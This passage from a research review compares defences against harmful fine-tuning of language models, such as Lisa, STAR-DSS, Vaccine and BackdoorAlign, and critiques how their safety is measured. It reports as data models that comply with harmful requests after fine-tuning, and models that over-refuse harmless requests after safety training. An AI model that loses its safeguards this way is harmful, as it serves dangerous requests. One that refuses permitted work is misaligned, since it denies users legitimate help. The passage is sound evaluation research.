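| SEAL | 13.03% | 15.77% | 34.19% |
| Lisa | 83.94% | 96.54% | 16.68% |
| First-token penalty | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% |
| STAR-DSS | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |
| Safe LoRA | 76.36% | 97.12% | 34.27% |
| Vaccine | 58.79% | 91.92% | 28.28% |

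Every method except SEAL also trained on the safety examples, so the first row is their baseline. Rejection sampling added about five points on AdvBench and nine on HEx-PHI, while STAR-DSS added eight and twelve. The gaps between the top methods are small. STAR-DSS beat Lisa by five of the 520 AdvBench requests and rejection sampling by 17, apparently in a single run.

SEAL used the safety data only to train its ranker, which then discarded the lowest-ranked fifth of the customer's data. A tenth of that data was harmful, so a good ranker could have removed all the harmful examples. The score of 15.77% suggests that many of them remained.

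Lisa's results are excellent except in the last column. It solved less than half as many maths problems as training with safety examples alone, probably because its penalty on moving the weights also slows down learning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found the reverse pattern on Qwen2.5-7B. Lisa matched ordinary fine-tuning's average task accuracy of 95.27% but left harmful scores of 26% to 45%, depending on how much of the data was harmful, compared with 67% to 71% for ordinary fine-tuning. A task on which models score 95% may need little movement of the weights, so the penalty reduces accuracy less there than in maths.

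Lisa may also be a poor choice for customers who fine-tune on benign data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences under shared conditions, found that Lisa beat ordinary LoRA training and Vaccine when 30% of the data were harmful. On benign data, Lisa's attack success rate reached 39%, while the rates for the other two were between 12% and 25%.

Vaccine's 91.92% on AdvBench calls for even more caution. The same model scored 0.09% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would earn about 25%. It could hardly produce a valid answer, so it may have been too damaged to write harmful responses.

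### Where the two comparisons disagree

Hu and colleagues also ran several of these methods in their GradShield experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same mixes of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful or identity-shifting examples. The table gives the ASR, as means and standard deviations over five runs for the identity-shifting data.

| Protection | LATharm | Anthropic red-teaming | Identity-shifting |
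|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% ± 11.6 |
| 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% ± 3.6 |
| BackdoorAlign, 11 examples | 84% | 2% | 11% ± 16.6 |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | – |

SEAL did badly in both comparisons. Safety examples did well in one comparison, but in the other they worked on two datasets and had almost no effect on the third, LATharm. BackdoorAlign averaged 11% over five runs on identity-shifting data, but the spread around that mean is possible only if at least one run went badly, with a result of around 30% or higher.

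One of Hu and colleagues' experiments comes very close to the 9:1:1 mix, because it used GSM8K as the customer's task.

| | *Shape it Up!* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Maths : harmful : safety examples | 9:1:1 | 10:1:1 |
| Harmful data | PureBad | LATharm |
| Standard training settings | 10 epochs, learning rate 0.000005 | 3 epochs with LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 |
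| AdvBench failures with safety examples | 10.5% | 96% |

The number of safety examples can't explain this. Both mixes had one safety example for each harmful one, drawn from the same collection. *Shape it Up!* gives only the ratio, but PureBad has 100 pairs, so using each pair once would mean 100 safety examples, the same number Hu and colleagues used.

A third study, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), found an effect with far fewer safety examples. It tested ordinary safety examples and BackdoorAlign as additions to its own proposal, which concerns the data used for the original safety training. The team built an aligned version of Llama-2-7B that gave unsafe answers to 3.33% of HEx-PHI requests, then fine-tuned it on four datasets. Safety examples of either kind made up 10% of each 100-example dataset. For the two larger datasets,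 the team added 3% ordinary safety examples or 1% BackdoorAlign examples. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

| Training data | No protection | Safety examples | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 PureBad examples | 64.00% | 44.33% | 27.33% |
| 100 list-format Alpaca examples | 69.67% | 60.67% | 53.67% |
| Alpaca | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |
| Dialogue summaries | 29.67% | 2.67% | 2.00% |

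Using ten safety examples against 100 harmful ones lowered the rate by 20 percentage points. In the GradShield experiment, using 100 safety examples against 100 LATharm examples lowered it by five percentage points with summaries and one with maths.

The model in Hu and colleagues' maths experiment really was complying with harmful requests, since GPT-4.1 gave its answers an average harmfulness of 4.98 out of 5. Their search for refusal phrases can exaggerate harm, but that does not explain the result either.

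Training length is also a weak explanation. Safety examples worked on identity-shifting data even though Hu and colleagues trained on it for five epochs at three times their usual learning rate. The settings listed for *Shape it Up!* may not apply to its safety-example run, because the paper reports keeping each rival method's original settings. Model size alone doesn't explain the results either, since Yi and colleagues also used LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that 100 safety examples cut unsafe answers from 53% to 32%.

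LATharm is therefore the most likely cause, perhaps in combination with the training settings. Safety examples helped in both experiments with PureBad. BackdoorAlign held the ASR to 3.64% in its developers' test on PureBad, but the ASR was still 84% on LATharm. LATharm's requests may resemble the AdvBench test requests more closely than the safety examples do, so that the model learns to comply with one style of request and refuse another. Nobody has tested this, though an easy way would be to train the same model separately on PureBad and LATharm, with everything else fixed.

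Safety examples don't always work better when the customer's data contain no harmful requests. The lack of harmful requests to contradict them may have helped in the identity-shifting result. But Hsiung and colleagues' list-format examples, which contained ordinary requests, did more damage than PureBad, and safety examples reduced that damage less.

In both large comparisons, the developers' own method came out at or near the top. Each team knew its own method best, which could have helped that method even if no one was unfair. For instance, the STAR-DSS team tuned that method's penalty weight but ran the rival methods at their published settings, although they acknowledge that the first-token penalty probably needs careful tuning for each new model.

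### One model, several scores

The two teams report different results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct even before any fine-tuning. *Shape it Up!* reports that 73.65% of the model's answers on AdvBench were safe, which leaves 26.35% unsafe. Hu and colleagues measured an ASR of 4% on 100 requests from the same set, and list 0% in their identity-shifting experiment. This gap of over 20 points is larger than the benefit that many papers report for their protection methods.

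Chance explains some differences of this kind. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of two models and two datasets five times, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the examples. Results varied most for a small Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so only the training seed varies. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, although the ranges overlapped. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. A team with only one run at each temperature could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect.

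Repeating the test on a single fine-tuned model also gave different results each time, and they generally varied more than the original model's. When asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, one model scolded the user the first time and wrote a xenophobic attack the second time.

A small test set adds its own uncertainty. If p is the measured ASR and n is the number of requests, the standard error is approximately

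$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 10% attack success rate (ASR) is 3 percentage points with 100 requests and 1.3 points with AdvBench's full 520. Some studies use far fewer requests. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares defences on ten harmful prompts with one run each, and states in its limitations section that a gap between refusal rates of 50% and 20% is not statistically significant. If two methods both had a true refusal rate of 35%, their measured rates in such a test would still differ by at least 30 points about a quarter of the time.

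Commercial services are even harder to study. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the model became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI applied its own safety measures during or after training, which would benefit users but hide the effect of the data.

### When the test questions and the judge change the answer

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up experiment from the same Canadian institute. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benign datasets. They used four LoRA settings, combining two ranks with two choices of which layers to train, and tested the models after each of five epochs. They measured safety on 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections, with Llama Guard-3-8B as the main judge.

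Safety usually fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with 27% harmful answers, was often safer. Only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. Task accuracy was generally highest at the end of training, so developers would probably deploy a late checkpoint. A study that stops after one epoch could therefore exaggerate how unsafe the deployed model would be.

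Fraser and colleagues had found no such recovery. In their runs, harmfulness rose or stayed high through all five epochs. The newer experiment used a learning rate ten times higher and a different judge, Llama Guard, which labels whether text is unsafe. Fraser's team used a classifier that comes with SORRY-Bench and labels whether an answer fulfils the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to their smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The recovery may therefore depend partly on whether the judge measures harmfulness or compliance.

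Compliance and harmfulness scores can differ because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, a model asked how to tamper with food might explain the dangers and suggest where to report a problem. For the models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and the two measures agreed better for larger models.

Two papers that each test safety on a single set of questions could reach opposite conclusions about the same fine-tuned model. After training on the maths problems in GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful requests taken from BeaverTails.

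Llama Guard sometimes labelled incoherent answers unsafe. Every training answer is a single letter in the ARC science questions, and "True" or "False" in BoolQ. Some models trained on these datasets kept answering that way whatever the question. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Qwen3-8B's measured harmfulness rose from 6.80% to 35.76% after training on ARC, but much of that rise may come from stray letters that could not help anyone commit a crime. Counting refusal phrases also overstates harmfulness, because an answer such as "C" contains no refusal.

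Other studies suggest that the problem goes beyond odd formats. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to jailbreak attacks and found that many were close to random guessing on some models' answers. A judge that agrees with people on one model's answers can fail on another's, and a protection that changes how a model writes could make a judge fail in the same way. The judge might then rate one method higher because of the style of its answers.

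Telling the judge what to count as harmful may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. A company that writes software for crime novelists could tell a judge to allow descriptions of murder, and the judge might still label many of them unsafe.

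### What a fair test would report

A fair test would choose training settings by task accuracy and only then measure safety, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose. This is closer to what a developer does. Their results for Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B show that a paper could make the method appear to reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on which settings it reported. Ordinary LoRA training solved 68.46% of GSM8K problems, with a harmful-answer rate of 6.93%. The safest version of Safe LoRA lowered that rate to 2.50% but solved only 49.73% of the problems, while the most accurate version had a rate of 3.18% and solved 67.78%.

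Evaluations should measure harmful compliance on several sets of requests, with one judge for compliance and another for harm, and people should check a sample of the verdicts. The results table should also include the original model and a model fine-tuned without protection, so readers can see how much fine-tuning increases harmful compliance when no safeguard is used.

Over-refusal should be reported separately from ASR. Neither of the large comparisons measured it, so a model that refused every question containing an alarming word could have done well on their safety tests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless requests after training only on safety data. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks reduced this to 14% to 17%, but the ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 2–3% to 5–8%,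 so ranking by ASR alone would favor the version that refused more harmless requests.

To catch incoherent answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a separate language model finds the text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t)\right)$$

T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the separate model gives every token a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, and garbled text scores much higher. A fluent answer to the wrong question can also have low perplexity, so someone should read a sample of the answers too. For a model trained to answer with single letters, the researchers also suggest rewriting the safety test as multiple-choice questions to see whether the model picks the harmful option.

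A comparison should put equal effort into tuning every method, including ordinary fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% just by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, and the model still performed well. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. If a new protection beats badly tuned ordinary fine-tuning by ten points, a lower learning rate might have achieved the same improvement.

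A shared benchmark would make the methods easier to compare, but the existing ones cover few of them. *TamperBench* (2026) includes seven ready-made defences, all of which harden the model before it is trained on the customer's data. None of them filters that data, adds safety examples to it or changes the prompt at deployment.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Comparing six methods with four settings and five seeds each takes 120 training runs for a single model and dataset. For each method, a team could instead try the four settings with one seed, choose the best setting on a separate set of questions, and repeat only that setting with four more seeds, for a total of 48 runs. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider this trade-off, because five runs of one model can be more informative than one run of each of five models.
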